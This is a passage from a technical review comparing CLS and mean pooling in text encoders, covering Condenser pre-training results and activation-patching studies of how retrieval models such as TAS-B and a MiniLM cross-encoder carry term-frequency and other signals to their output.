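| Natural Questions (top 20, %) | about 60,000 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| TriviaQA (top 20, %) | 1,000 | 68.0 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| TriviaQA (top 20, %) | about 60,000 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 |

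Condenser's lead over BERT is largest when training data is scarce, as the readiness argument predicts. The comparison with ICT is slightly unfair to it because Gao and Callan removed the original ICT model's final linear layer.

Sentence similarity showed the same pattern. With 500 training pairs from the STS benchmark, BERT reached a rank correlation (times 100) of 68.6 and Condenser 76.6. With all of the roughly 6,000 pairs, the scores were 82.5 and 85.6. With 500 pairs, BERT nearly matched Condenser, scoring 76.4, if it had first trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

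Condenser had almost no advantage over BERT at judging whether two sentences came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. With 1,000 training examples, BERT scored 0.72 and Condenser 0.73, and with the full training set both scored 0.80. Gao and Callan point out that this task closely resembles next-sentence prediction. BERT's CLS vector thus seems to have been ready for this task because it was the one kind that pre-training had covered.

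### Whether the bottleneck explains the gains

The results show that Condenser's pre-training helps, but not that the CLS bottleneck is the reason, because Condenser also had eight more epochs of pre-training than the BERT baseline. One control would give BERT eight more epochs of ordinary masked-word prediction. Another would keep the Condenser head but feed it late vectors at every position, which removes only the bottleneck. Gao and Callan report neither. Fine-tuning both models with mean pooling would also test the bottleneck explanation, because Condenser's lead should shrink if it comes from what pre-training stored at CLS.

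As evidence for the mechanism, the Condenser paper reports the entropy of CLS attention at each layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia sections. Fine-tuning changed this profile drastically in BERT but only slightly in ICT and Condenser, which fits the readiness argument. However, ICT and Condenser had very different profiles, so good retrieval doesn't require one particular pattern. Although ICT's attention was "ready" by this measure, ICT did no better than BERT with the full MS MARCO data (0.307 against 0.309), so something else must explain at least part of Condenser's 0.338.

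Gao and Callan also credit Condenser with resistance to noisy training data. As Zhao and colleagues note, most MS MARCO queries have only one passage labelled as relevant, so some passages treated as non-matches in training are really matches. This problem is worst for hard negatives. RocketQA, a competing system, dropped from 0.333 to 0.260 when it trained on unfiltered hard negatives, whereas Condenser rose from 0.338 to 0.366. But plain BERT also rose, from 0.309 to 0.334, using hard negatives that a Condenser model had selected. The gains for Condenser and BERT are nearly equal, so the choice of negatives is a more likely explanation for them than anything about the CLS vector.

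Patching the bottleneck during pre-training would test it directly. One would replace the Condenser head's late CLS vector with one from an unrelated text, keep the early vectors, and measure how much worse the head predicts the hidden words. If it did about as well as before, the CLS vector was contributing little.

### Adding a contrastive loss

Even if the CLS vector is full of information, its similarity to other CLS vectors may mean little. The Condenser head can extract information from it through nonlinear steps that a dot product doesn't have. Gao and Callan (2021), in *Unsupervised Corpus Aware Language Model Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval*, address this with coCondenser, which adds a contrastive loss on the late CLS vectors. Each batch contains two random spans from every document. For a span $a$ and its partner $a'$ from the same document, the loss is

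$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\log \frac{e^{h_a \cdot h_{a'}}}{\sum_{b \neq a} e^{h_a \cdot h_b}}$$

where $h_a$ is the late CLS vector of span $a$ and $b$ runs over all other spans in the batch. The loss pulls spans of one document together and pushes spans of different documents apart, and it needs no labelled queries.

On MS MARCO, the contrastive stage raised the score from 0.338 to 0.357 without hard negatives and from 0.366 to 0.382 with them. With hard negatives, the share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000 results rose from 97.4 to 98.4 per cent. But the contrastive stage trains on the same collection the model later searches, so some of the gain may come from extra exposure to those texts. Gao and Callan also didn't test the contrastive loss on a plain BERT, so it is unclear how much coCondenser's performance still depends on the Condenser architecture.

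RetroMAE, a pre-training method from 2022, tightens the bottleneck. Its encoder turns a lightly masked text into a CLS vector, and a single-layer decoder has to reconstruct the text from that vector and a heavily masked copy. Because the copy contains so little of the text, the decoder depends on the CLS vector much more than the Condenser head does.

This kind of pre-training better suits models with CLS pooling, such as IBM's 2026 Granite models. EmbeddingGemma (2025) and Giga-Embeddings (2026) average over all positions, so putting more sentence information into the CLS vector would have no obvious benefit for them.

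### Swapping the readout of a finished encoder

Many comparisons of CLS and mean pooling keep the encoder's weights fixed and change only the readout, so the encoder cannot adapt to it. They measure what earlier training happened to leave at each position.

The large gap that Reimers and Gurevych found between the two readouts of plain BERT, 29.19 against 54.81, comes from such a swap. They also trained a logistic regression classifier on the same frozen vectors for seven tasks, such as recognising sentiment or question type. The CLS vector averaged 84.66 per cent and the mean 84.94. They attribute the difference between the two tests to cosine similarity treating all components equally, while a classifier can give more weight to the useful ones. The CLS vector evidently holds a good deal of information about the sentence, in directions that barely affect cosine similarity. But the tasks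 also differ, and recognising sentiment may need less of a sentence's content than judging similarity.

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Zólyomi et al., October 2025) compared readouts on frozen text, image and time-series models, training only a linear layer on top. For BERT, the mean beat a single token on all four text tasks. The paper uses the label "last" for both last-token and CLS readouts, so it isn't certain which token was used for BERT.

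In Ennadir and colleagues' test of recognising bird species, a small vision transformer scored 77.5 per cent with its class token and 71.5 with the mean. LipsFormer, an image model without a class token, scored 48.8 with its last token and 72.2 with the mean. They attribute the class token's strength to the importance of local detail in such tasks. A simpler explanation is the difference in earlier training. Vision transformers are normally pre-trained to classify images from the class token, whereas LipsFormer's last token had not been trained to represent the whole image.

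They also derive a bound on how far a small change in the input can move the output, and it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ for the mean than for a single token. The factor comes from the readout. If the final vectors change by $d_1, \dots, d_n$, then

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \Big\rVert \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

while a single vector can change by as much as the whole square root. But the mean reaches its bound when all the $d_i$ are equal, and in that case the CLS vector moves exactly as far as the mean does. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a more stable embedding from averaging if the encoder spreads a change evenly over all positions.

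### Training an encoder through each readout

Training the encoder removes most of the gap between CLS and mean pooling. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT with each readout, using NLI data for one set of models and the STS benchmark for another. They tested both sets on the benchmark's development set and averaged the scores over ten random seeds. The table compares these results with those for frozen BERT. All scores are percentages or rank correlations times 100.

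| Study | Test | Encoder | Single token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Gurevych | STS benchmark, cosine | frozen | 16.50 | 46.35 |
| Reimers and Gurevych | Seven tasks, trained classifier | frozen | 84.66 | 84.94 |
| Ennadir and colleagues | STS benchmark, trained linear layer | frozen | 58.7 | 71.3 |
| Ennadir and colleagues | Banking queries, trained linear layer | frozen | 77.2 | 85.1 |
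| Ennadir and colleagues | Tweet sentiment, trained linear layer | frozen | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Reimers and Gurevych | STS benchmark, after NLI training | trained | 79.80 | 80.78 |
| Reimers and Gurevych | STS benchmark, after STS training | trained | 86.62 | 87.44 |

On the STS benchmark, a 30-point difference between the frozen readouts shrank to less than one point after training, though the comparison is approximate because the frozen scores are for the test set. Other design choices mattered much more. In the NLI training, a classifier receives a combination of the two sentence embeddings, and leaving out their element-wise difference lowered the score from 80.78 to 66.04.

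How well an encoder adapts to a readout also depends on the loss. Max pooling did almost as well as the other pooling methods after NLI training, at 79.07, but reached only 69.92 after training on the STS benchmark.

The 2021 SimCSE paper made a similar comparison for its contrastive method. The choice of readout made little difference with labelled training pairs, but without labels, training with an MLP on top of the CLS vector and removing the MLP afterwards worked best.

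Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (2025), in *MaxPoolBERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine GLUE language-understanding tasks and tried to get more information into the vector that the classifier uses. Their baseline classifies from the final CLS vector. One variant takes the largest value of each component over the CLS vectors of the last three layers. Another adds an attention layer in which CLS attends once more to all the final vectors. The full MaxPoolBERT takes the maximum over the last three layers at every position and then applies the extra attention layer. They didn't test plain mean pooling.

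| Readout | GLUE average | STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| Final CLS vector | 79.63 | 88.47 |
| Maximum over three CLS vectors | 80.02 | 88.97 |
| Extra attention layer | 80.70 | 88.04 |
| MaxPoolBERT | 80.88 | 88.22 |

The extra attention layer lets BERT's last-layer outputs at the word positions affect the classifier, which they can't do in the baseline. MaxPoolBERT's gains come from four small datasets, and its scores on the other five tasks, including sentence similarity, are on balance slightly lower than the baseline's. If fine-tuned CLS vectors were missing much of what the tasks need, the extra layer should have helped on every task. More than a third of the total gain comes from WNLI, which has 634 training examples. Accuracy there rose from 49.8 to 55.4 per cent, but the baseline varied by about 6 points between its three random seeds.

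Behrendt and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which classifying from other token positions instead of CLS changed accuracy only slightly. This suggests that fine-tuning can turn almost any position into a usable readout, and that CLS has this role mainly because of convention and training.

### What the scores leave open

Encoders with similar scores can differ in how they gather sentence information internally. An encoder with CLS pooling can leave this information spread over all positions until its last layer, then average it into CLS with uniform attention. Another might collect it at CLS gradually, from the first layer on. If both produce the same vector for every text, they get the same score on every benchmark, but a circuit search would find different heads working at different positions.

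A difference in scores is just as hard to interpret. Mean pooling's 0.8-point lead in Sentence-BERT could come from better access to the words, or merely from a learning rate that happens to suit it. Under either explanation, we still wouldn't know at which layer the model combines information from different words.

Swapping the readout after training, for example by averaging the final vectors of an encoder trained with CLS pooling, would reveal a little more. If the similarity scores remain good, the word positions must also contain sentence-level information in a usable form. If the scores get much worse, that information may be missing, or it may lie in directions that barely affect cosine similarity, as in plain BERT's CLS vector. The swap tests only the final vectors, so identifying the layer or the heads that moved the information requires interventions inside the trained network.

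## Tracing a signal into the classification token of a retrieval model

In 2024, Chen and colleagues made such interventions in TAS-B, the CLS-pooled bi-encoder. TAS-B is built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and has six layers with twelve attention heads each. *Efficiently Teaching an Effective Dense Retriever with Balanced Topic Aware Sampling* (2021) describes its training, which used other models as teachers and took less than 48 hours on one consumer graphics card. The model scores a document against a query by taking the dot product of their CLS vectors.

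Chen and colleagues studied how TAS-B processes repeated words. When two documents are the same length, a search engine should normally give a higher score to the one that contains a query word more often. Retrieval researchers call this rule the TFC1 axiom. Chen and colleagues added a query word to a document and looked for the parts of TAS-B that were responsible for the resulting rise in score.

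### One document pair

Chen and colleagues used the example query "average snowfall nyc" and the document "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." They made two versions of the document, one ending with an extra "snowfall" and the other with the filler word "a". The versions have the same length, so their positions match one to one. They then patched activations from the "snowfall" version into the filler version, one at a time, keeping the query's embedding fixed.

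Two groups repeated the study in 2025. One of the resulting papers, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025), gives the formula that Chen and colleagues used. The formula is ordinary recovery, with the "snowfall" version as the clean text and the filler version as the corrupted one.

For each of about 6,800 queries, Chen and colleagues took the 100 best-matching MS MARCO documents and added one query word to each. They kept the 100 queries for which this changed the scores most. This selection gives a strong signal to trace, but the results describe queries that are unusually sensitive to an added word.

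To compare documents with different wording, they sorted the tokens into six classes.

| Token class | In the example |
|---|---|
| CLS | the CLS token |
| Injected term | the "snowfall" added at the end |
| Existing occurrences of that term | the "snowfall" in the original sentence |
| Other query terms | "average", "NYC" |
| Other tokens | "The", "is", "75", "cm" and so on |
| SEP | the SEP token |

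They patched the residual stream at one position at a time and then summarised the results by token class. If many ordinary words each carry a small part of the signal, each patch has only a small effect, and the class looks unimportant even if its words matter a lot together.

### Where the signal sits at each layer

The architecture fixes the results at both ends of the network. Before layer 0, the two versions differ only at the injected position, provided the added word is a single token. A patch there turns "a" into "snowfall", so recovery is exactly 1, and a patch anywhere else changes nothing. After layer 5, recovery is 1 at CLS and 0 everywhere else. The signal therefore has to move from the injected word to CLS whatever the model has learned, and the experiment can only show when it moves and which positions it passes through.

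Chen and colleagues found that in TAS-B the effect of patching stays at occurrences of the query word through the early layers and shifts to CLS late, in layers 4 and 5. They patched the residual stream as it enters each layer, so an effect at CLS in layer 4 means that heads in layers 0 to 3 have already moved some of the signal there.

In the reproduction by Savolainen and colleagues, the injected word had a larger effect than CLS at the input to layer 4. At the input to layer 5, CLS had the largest effect and the injected word had only a weak one. Most of the transfer therefore probably happens in layer 4's attention, with a smaller part before it and the rest in layer 5. This estimate is rough because recoveries at different positions need not add up to 1.

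### The misplaced filler word

Chen and colleagues also found a large effect at the existing occurrences of the query word, even though both versions of the document contain them. When they added the word at the beginning of the document instead, the effect was entirely at the added word. They inferred that TAS-B stores most of the term-frequency information at a word's first occurrence. This may be because its training documents begin with their titles, which could teach the model to give early words more weight.

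The other reproduction, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (Van Marken and Petcu, 2025), found a mistake in the code. The paper describes the filler word as being at the end of the document, but the code put it elsewhere. Correcting this shifted most of the effect from the existing occurrences to the injected word, though the existing ones kept some influence.

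A misplaced filler does harm because it shifts the words out of alignment. Suppose it stood at the front:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Snowfall" version | The | average | snowfall | is |
| Filler version | a | The | average | snowfall |

A patch at position 3 before layer 0 now replaces "average" with "snowfall", so the filler version contains "snowfall" twice. Its score may well rise, but only because the patch added the word. The existing occurrence would look important even if the model made no special use of it.

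With the filler in the right place, the evidence for a special role of the first occurrence is weak. A word added at the front is both the injected word and the first occurrence, so that test can't separate the two. When the word is added at the end, it is the last occurrence and still has the largest effect. A simpler explanation is that the signal mostly stays where the two versions differ until it reaches CLS, and attention copies a little of it to the other occurrences.

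Savolainen and colleagues did find a clear effect at existing occurrences in layer 4. But they used the finished dataset from the original study, which may have contained the misplaced filler, so their agreement with Chen and colleagues on this point is not independent confirmation. The shift to CLS in layers 4 and 5 is better supported, since van Marken and Petcu also found it with the corrected documents.

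### Four early heads, or three

Chen and colleagues then patched each of the 72 heads at all positions. Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out, and patching them in restored more than the whole score difference, which means that other parts of the model normally offset some of these heads' effect. The heads had this effect for the most relevant tenth of each query's documents, but almost no effect for the least relevant tenth.

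The heads seem to have different functions. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the injected word attends mostly to other occurrences of the same word, so these heads can detect repetition. In the middle layers, attention shifts from the repeated words mostly to SEP. Chen and colleagues suggested that the early heads mark repeated words and that 2.3 and 3.8 combine these marks into a broader relevance signal, but they didn't test the connection between the two groups, which would require path patching from 0.9 or 1.6 to the later heads.

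They also patched these four heads one token class at a time. Head 0.9 had its effect at the injected word and head 1.6 at the existing occurrences. Head 3.8 raised the score at both the existing occurrences and CLS, so it could account for some of the signal already in CLS at the start of layer 4. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version contained a plotting error and reported that the early heads recovered more than 75 per cent of the score at repeated words alone. The four heads are the same in both versions.

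The two reproductions agree on most of these heads, but only for words added at the end of a document.

| Study | Word added at the end | Word added at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | not reported |
| Savolainen and colleagues | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3, 3.8 | values near zero; three of the four are the lowest of all heads |
| Van Marken and Petcu | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 have a negative effect |

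Head 3.8 disappeared from the list when van Marken and Petcu corrected the filler, so its apparent role may have come from the misalignment. The change of sign is a more serious problem. An extra query word normally raises the score wherever it is added. If these heads only signalled that the word occurs more often, patching them in should raise the score in both cases. But when the word comes first, patching them in lowers the score, so the rise must have another cause. The heads respond to repetition, but "term-frequency heads" is too simple a name for them.

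Chen and colleagues also removed the four heads, either by setting their outputs to zero or by replacing those outputs with averages, and performance fell significantly. This supports the claim that the model uses these heads, but doesn't show that it uses them specifically for counting, because a head that detects repeated words could help in many other ways.

In a companion test, Chen and colleagues replaced all occurrences of a query word with filler, and no head stood out. They thought this might be because the four heads only amplify relevance that is already there. Van Marken and Petcu found a simpler explanation. Only 1,029 documents, about a tenth of the total, had contained the word. In the rest, the original and altered versions were identical, so there was no difference to recover.

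### When an added word lowers the score

TAS-B doesn't always follow the axiom. Van Marken and Petcu appended the query word $K$ times to one version and $K+1$ times to the other. At $K=1$, the extra occurrence lowered the score in about 8 per cent of pairs, roughly the same as in the main experiment. The share rose to 39 per cent by $K=10$ and then levelled off.

In such pairs, the denominator of the recovery formula is negative, because it is the difference between the two versions' scores. A patch that lowers the score then gets a positive recovery, because it moves the score towards the other version's. If an average includes these pairs, a positive value no longer means that a head raises the score in response to an extra query word. Savolainen and colleagues had the same problem when they built new datasets. Van Marken and Petcu removed such pairs from their experiments with repeated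 additions, so those results describe only cases where the model behaves as the axiom requires.

Those experiments tested a second axiom, that each additional occurrence of a query word should add less than the one before. As $K$ grew, the injected words mattered less and the other query words mattered more. From $K=5$ on, only the other query words still helped. This fits the axiom, but a document ending in six copies of "snowfall" is unlike anything in the training data.

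Van Marken and Petcu also report that the effects of heads 0.9, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9 grow logarithmically with $K$, up to $K = 5$, which they take as evidence that the heads implement the axiom. But the score difference in the denominator of recovery shrinks as $K$ grows. If a head moves the score by 0.2 each time while the difference falls from 2 to 1, recovery doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 even though the head's behaviour hasn't changed. The raw changes in score would be better evidence.

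### Spanish, Chinese and document length

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the tests with Spanish and Chinese translations of MS MARCO. The results by token class resembled the English ones. The signal was at the injected word first and at CLS in the later layers. But when they patched individual heads, none stood out in either language. They suggest that TAS-B has no well-developed attention patterns for these languages because it was trained on English.

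Some signal has to end up at CLS in any language, so finding it there in Spanish and Chinese is not evidence of a shared mechanism. The similar timing is more informative, but different heads could produce similar timing, and the missing heads suggest that they may.

To study document length, Savolainen and colleagues roughly doubled each document by adding copies of "guantanamo", a word that appears in none of the queries or documents, because adding a single word hadn't lowered the scores consistently enough. In the comparison version, padding tokens replaced the added words. Patching had an effect only at CLS in the later layers, so they concluded that the model stores document length there.

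Part of this result probably follows from the set-up. If the padding mask stayed on in the patched runs, nothing at the padded positions could have reached CLS, so patching them could not have had any effect. The original words could still have carried information about length, but if each carried a small share, patching one position at a time would have had little effect. CLS would be the first place where the shares were combined.

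The results for individual heads fit this explanation. With the extra words at the end, almost every head had a mildly positive effect. With the words at the beginning, two heads stood out as positive and two as negative, but they stood out far less than the heads in the original study. The experiment also changes more than length, because half of each long document is one irrelevant word repeated.

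### Why no late head stands out

All the heads that Chen and colleagues singled out are in layers 0 to 3, but most of the signal moves to CLS after that. Only attention can bring information to the CLS position, so heads in layers 4 and 5 must carry it there. Chen and colleagues explain that individual heads are no longer pivotal by then because "the relevance computation has stabilized". This can't be the whole explanation, because a patch at the injected word's position still changes the score at the input to layer 4, so some head in layer 4 or 5 must attend to that position.

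One possibility is that many heads each carry part of the signal to CLS. Suppose an extra "snowfall" raises the score by 2 points, and 20 of the 24 heads in layers 4 and 5 contribute equally to that increase through what they write to CLS. Patching any one of them raises the score by 0.1 points, a recovery of only 0.05.

Activation patching tends to favour heads that act before the signal splits up over heads that each carry one part of it. Patching head 0.9 changes the vector at the injected word, and the model then recomputes everything that follows. All 20 late heads read the changed vector and pass the difference on to CLS. If head 0.9 causes half of the relevant change at that word, its recovery is about 0.5, even though it carries nothing to CLS itself.

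Redundancy is a less likely explanation. If heads 4.1 and 4.5 each delivered the complete signal and the model needed it only once, removing either head would seem to have no effect, because the other would make up for it. But Chen and colleagues inserted the signal into a run that lacked it. With this method, patching either redundant head alone would restore the full score, so both would stand out.

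Conversely, their test could miss two heads whose outputs raise the score only in combination, because inserting either output alone does little. The layer's MLP could create such a dependence, because it processes the heads' outputs together.

Patching the outputs of all twelve heads in a layer at the CLS position would test whether the heads jointly move the signal there. Both groups did the equivalent by patching the layer's attention output at CLS. Chen and colleagues saw no notable effect. Savolainen and colleagues saw an effect in the later layers, but it was smaller than the effect of patching the residual stream at CLS. This is expected, because the residual stream also contains what CLS collected in earlier layers.

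This gives some support to the idea of many small contributions. Chen and colleagues also mention a few heads in layer 4 with medium effects and suggest that these may work together. To test whether the heads depend on one another, one would compare the sum of the twelve single-head effects at CLS with the effect of patching all twelve at once. If the two match, the heads make separate small contributions, whereas a much larger joint effect would mean that they depend on one another.

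### Late heads for a different signal

Late heads do stand out in TAS-B when the documents differ only in gendered words. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) compared such documents using 118 search queries and five bi-encoders, including TAS-B. One article, for example, explained why nursing is a great career for "women", for "men" or for "you". In TAS-B, path patching to the final residual stream showed the largest effects for heads 5.3 and 5.11 in the last layer and weaker effects for 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10 in the layer before. MiniLM was an exception among the five models, with smaller effects spread over more heads.

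For heads in the last layer, path patching and activation patching are equivalent here, because only that layer's MLP comes after them and Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff recomputed the MLPs. If path patching found last-layer heads that activation patching had missed, the reason must be the documents, the signal or the criterion for standing out. Chen et al. counted a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, a test that even a small effect can pass. When they traced the connections between heads in TAS-B, the strongest ran from head 4.1 to head 5.3. Its effect was 0.08 for male against female wording and 0.03 to 0.04 when one version was neutral, on a scale where 0 means no effect.

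Replacing the same heads' outputs with averages reduced most score differences, but not the largest ones between gendered and neutral wording. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads might also carry information about matching words, as Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff believe, partly because of this result. But if these heads carried the match, averaging their outputs should have reduced the advantage of the document containing "partner". It didn't, which suggests that much of the matching signal bypasses these heads.

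Their other reason is that the heads attend more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. A bi-encoder reads the document without the query, so no head can attend to a word because it matches the query. The heads probably favour words that are central to a document's topic, and in relevant documents those are often the query words.

The two studies would then be consistent. Changing a gendered word affects CLS largely through a few late heads, while the effect of adding another occurrence of a query word is spread over many heads. The obvious way to check would be to run both tests on TAS-B with the same measure and criterion, but nobody has done this.

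The layer where the signal reaches CLS can also vary between models with the same readout. In another CLS-pooled DistilBERT model, the gender signal had an effect at CLS only when the researchers patched the attention output, not when they patched the stream entering a layer. Any signal that reached CLS before layer 5, the last layer, would already be in the stream entering that layer, so most of the transfer in this model probably happens in layer 5.

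### Four collecting heads in a cross-encoder

The evidence is clearer in a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the document together. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a 12-layer MiniLM model whose classifier computes the score from the final CLS vector. They took the document pairs from the TAS-B study and appended either a query word or a word with a similar meaning, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec". Path patching from each head to the score singled out heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10, each of which raised the score by more than 30 per cent. The same four heads stood out for both kinds of word.

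In these heads, CLS attends to the words of the query. Head 10.1 attends mostly to the rarest word. The correlation between attention and word rarity is 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.80 for 10.7, and 0.78 for 10.4. Head 10.10 attends mostly to common words. Because the four heads split the query words by rarity, CLS receives information about all of them.

By that point the query words already hold the results of the comparison with the document. Lu and colleagues traced these results to 13 "matching heads" in layers 0 to 8, in which tokens attend to identical or similar tokens elsewhere in the input. Two heads in between, 8.10 and 9.11, spread information about the rarer query words to the other query words. Replacing the matching heads' outputs with averages lowered the mean score of the documents with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

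They compare the whole circuit to BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains each query word. Rare words count more, each repetition adds less than the last, and the score is adjusted for document length. One direction in the embedding matrix tracks how rare a word is, and changing a word's value along it mostly moved the cross-encoder's scores as BM25 would predict. A linear model built from this direction and the matching heads' attention had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's scores on 12 other datasets, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

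The linear model was less successful at ranking. Its median NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered, was 0.43, compared with 0.50 for both BM25 and the cross-encoder. The circuit as described accounts for much of the variation in scores but omits something that affects the order of the top results.

As in TAS-B, the signal has to reach CLS by the final layer, so only the layer where it arrives is informative. In the cross-encoder, CLS receives the match information at layer 10, one layer earlier than it must.

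A likely reason for the concentration in a few heads is that the cross-encoder receives the query along with the document. It can compare their words early on and store the results at a handful of query tokens, from which CLS collects them. TAS-B must encode each document as a single vector that serves every possible query. Someone might search for "snowfall", "nyc" or "75 cm", so its late heads have to bring all of this to CLS at once, and the effect of one extra word is only a small part of what they carry. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it.

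### The same comparison with one method

The two circuits are hard to compare directly because they come from different methods. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied activation patching to the heads of both kinds of model in *MechIR*, which presents a software package for such experiments on search models. They added query words to texts from a sample of 1,000 in two standard search tests, using a random word in one condition and the query's most distinctive word in the other. They showed the results for highly relevant texts.

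In the bi-encoder, the effects were spread across heads, with no single head responding strongly. Different later heads responded to query words in general and to distinctive query words. Patching the early layers often lowered the score. In the cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently to both kinds of word, mostly in the final layers, with some strong effects in the middle layers.

This contrast can't be attributed to CLS pooling with certainty, because Parry and colleagues don't name the bi-encoder behind it. TAS-B, and therefore CLS pooling, is a reasonable guess, since they mention it as an example of a model that *MechIR* supports, and the package's PyPI page uses it to show how to load one. However, according to the same page, the package's bi-encoder class allows several forms of pooling.

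If the model was TAS-B, the result may also mean that the four early heads (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8) matter a great deal for queries whose scores change greatly when a word is repeated, and much less for ordinary queries. Chen and colleagues selected the 100 queries with the largest changes in score, whereas Parry and colleagues sampled texts by relevance. Running the corrected document pairs on a random sample of queries would test this explanation.

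## Tracing a signal when the output is an average

In TAS-B and the cross-encoder, the signal has to end up at CLS. A mean-pooled encoder doesn't require the signal to reach any single token position, but researchers can still look for the layer by which the encoder has put the relevant information into a form that survives averaging.

Kulumba and colleagues looked for that layer in their May 2026 authorship study. Each test item has three passages: an anchor, a match from a different paper by the same group of authors, and a non-match by other authors in the same field. Because the topics are similar, the encoder has to rely largely on style.

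### Three ways to compare two passages

All the trained encoders start from ModernBERT-base and differ in how they score a pair. The mean-pooled encoder takes the cosine between two averages. Late interaction keeps every token vector, finds the best match in the other passage for each token of the anchor $a$, and adds up those best matches:

$$s_{\text{LI}}(a, p) = \sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i^a, h_j^p)$$

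Suppose the anchor is "river froze", the other text is "lake froze solid", and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | lake | froze | solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| froze | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The score is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. Reversing the roles would raise it to 2.2, because "solid" would add its best match of 0.6.

Patch-level late interaction averages neighbouring tokens in groups of $n$, then applies the same rule to the group vectors. The groups are called patches, a term unrelated to activation patching.

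*HALvest-Contrastive* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2024) describes how these encoders were trained. For four-sentence passages, the table gives Recall@20, the share of anchors whose match is among the top 20 results. E5 is a general-purpose embedding model with no authorship training.

| Encoder trained with | Passages compared by | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | mean pooling | 0.121 |
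| Mean pooling | late interaction | 0.147 |
| Late interaction | late interaction | 0.485 |
| Groups of two tokens | groups of two tokens | 0.497 |
| Groups of five tokens | groups of five tokens | 0.478 |
| Groups with learned boundaries | apparently one group per passage | 0.452 |
| E5's own training | mean pooling | 0.167 |
| E5's own training | late interaction | 0.203 |

Late interaction finds four times as many matches as mean pooling. But the mean-pooled encoder is a weak baseline, since E5 beats it and also uses mean pooling, with no authorship training. On fan fiction, which none of the encoders had been trained on, the mean-pooled encoder ranked the right passage higher in 52 per cent of triplets, where guessing would give 50. E5 did so in 63 per cent and late interaction in 72.

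### Readable and used information

Kulumba and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap: either the encoders learned different things because they were trained with different scoring rules, or they learned much the same information and the scoring rules differ in how well they extract that information. They favoured the second because of a probing experiment.

For each layer, they averaged the token vectors of a passage and trained a linear regression on the average to predict stylistic features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words like "the". They used 10,000 passages for training and 2,000 for testing. The best $R^2$ for mean word length was 0.575 in the mean-pooled encoder, 0.580 with late interaction, 0.579 with two-token groups and 0.576 in E5. For the frequency of "the", it was 0.496 in all four.

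A probe shows that information is readable, meaning that some simple function of the vectors predicts it. The model uses that information only if changing it would change the output. An encoder can carry a perfectly readable punctuation count that has no effect on its similarity scores. Kulumba and colleagues make this distinction, which is why they went on to patching.

But the probes can't decide between the two explanations either. Most of the probed features are averages of simple token properties. The frequency of "the" in a passage of $m$ tokens is

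$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i = \text{the}]$$

so a probe can estimate it from the average of the starting vectors, before any attention has taken place. Features like this will be about equally readable in almost any encoder, whatever fine-tuning did to it. The probes also read averaged vectors, so their success shows that these features survive averaging. In their limitations section, Kulumba and colleagues warn against concluding that the encoders' full representations are equivalent.

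Changing the readout of a finished encoder is a better test, and the table contains one. If the mean-pooled encoder had learned the same things as the others and merely had a poor readout, late interaction should bring its recall close to 0.485. It brings it to 0.147. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what training did to the encoder. (Late interaction does need the information in directions that affect cosines, so the encoder could still hold it in a form that only a trained classifier would find.)

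The encoder with learned boundaries supports the same conclusion, if its description is right. A small added network estimated the probability that a new group starts at each token. During training, the boundaries were drawn at random from these probabilities, which settled near one third. At test time, a new group started only where the probability was above one half, so each passage became a single group. Late interaction between two single groups is the cosine between two averages, which is mean pooling. In *HALvest-Contrastive*, Kulumba and colleagues say that the resulting numbers "track mean pooling", yet the encoder's score of 0.452 is nearly four times the 0.121 for mean pooling. Either the test did not use one group per passage, or an average works well as a readout when the encoder has trained with a different rule. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

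### The same loss at different temperatures

The training temperature could account for much of this. Kulumba and colleagues used 0.5 for all the encoders, though they note that 0.05 to 0.1 is typical in passage retrieval. They chose the higher value because late interaction adds up many cosines and produces large scores, but they also used it for mean pooling, where the score is a single cosine.

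With 130 tokens, a late-interaction score is 130 times the average best match, so dividing the score by a temperature of 0.5 is the same as dividing the average best match by about 0.004. If one non-matching passage has an average best match of 0.6 and another has 0.5, the loss gradient for the first is $e^{13/0.5}$ (about 200 billion) times as large as for the second. If the mean-pooled encoder gives the same two passages cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio is $e^{0.1/0.5}$, about 1.2. Training with late interaction therefore concentrates on the most confusing passages, while training with mean pooling at this temperature weights them almost the same as any others.

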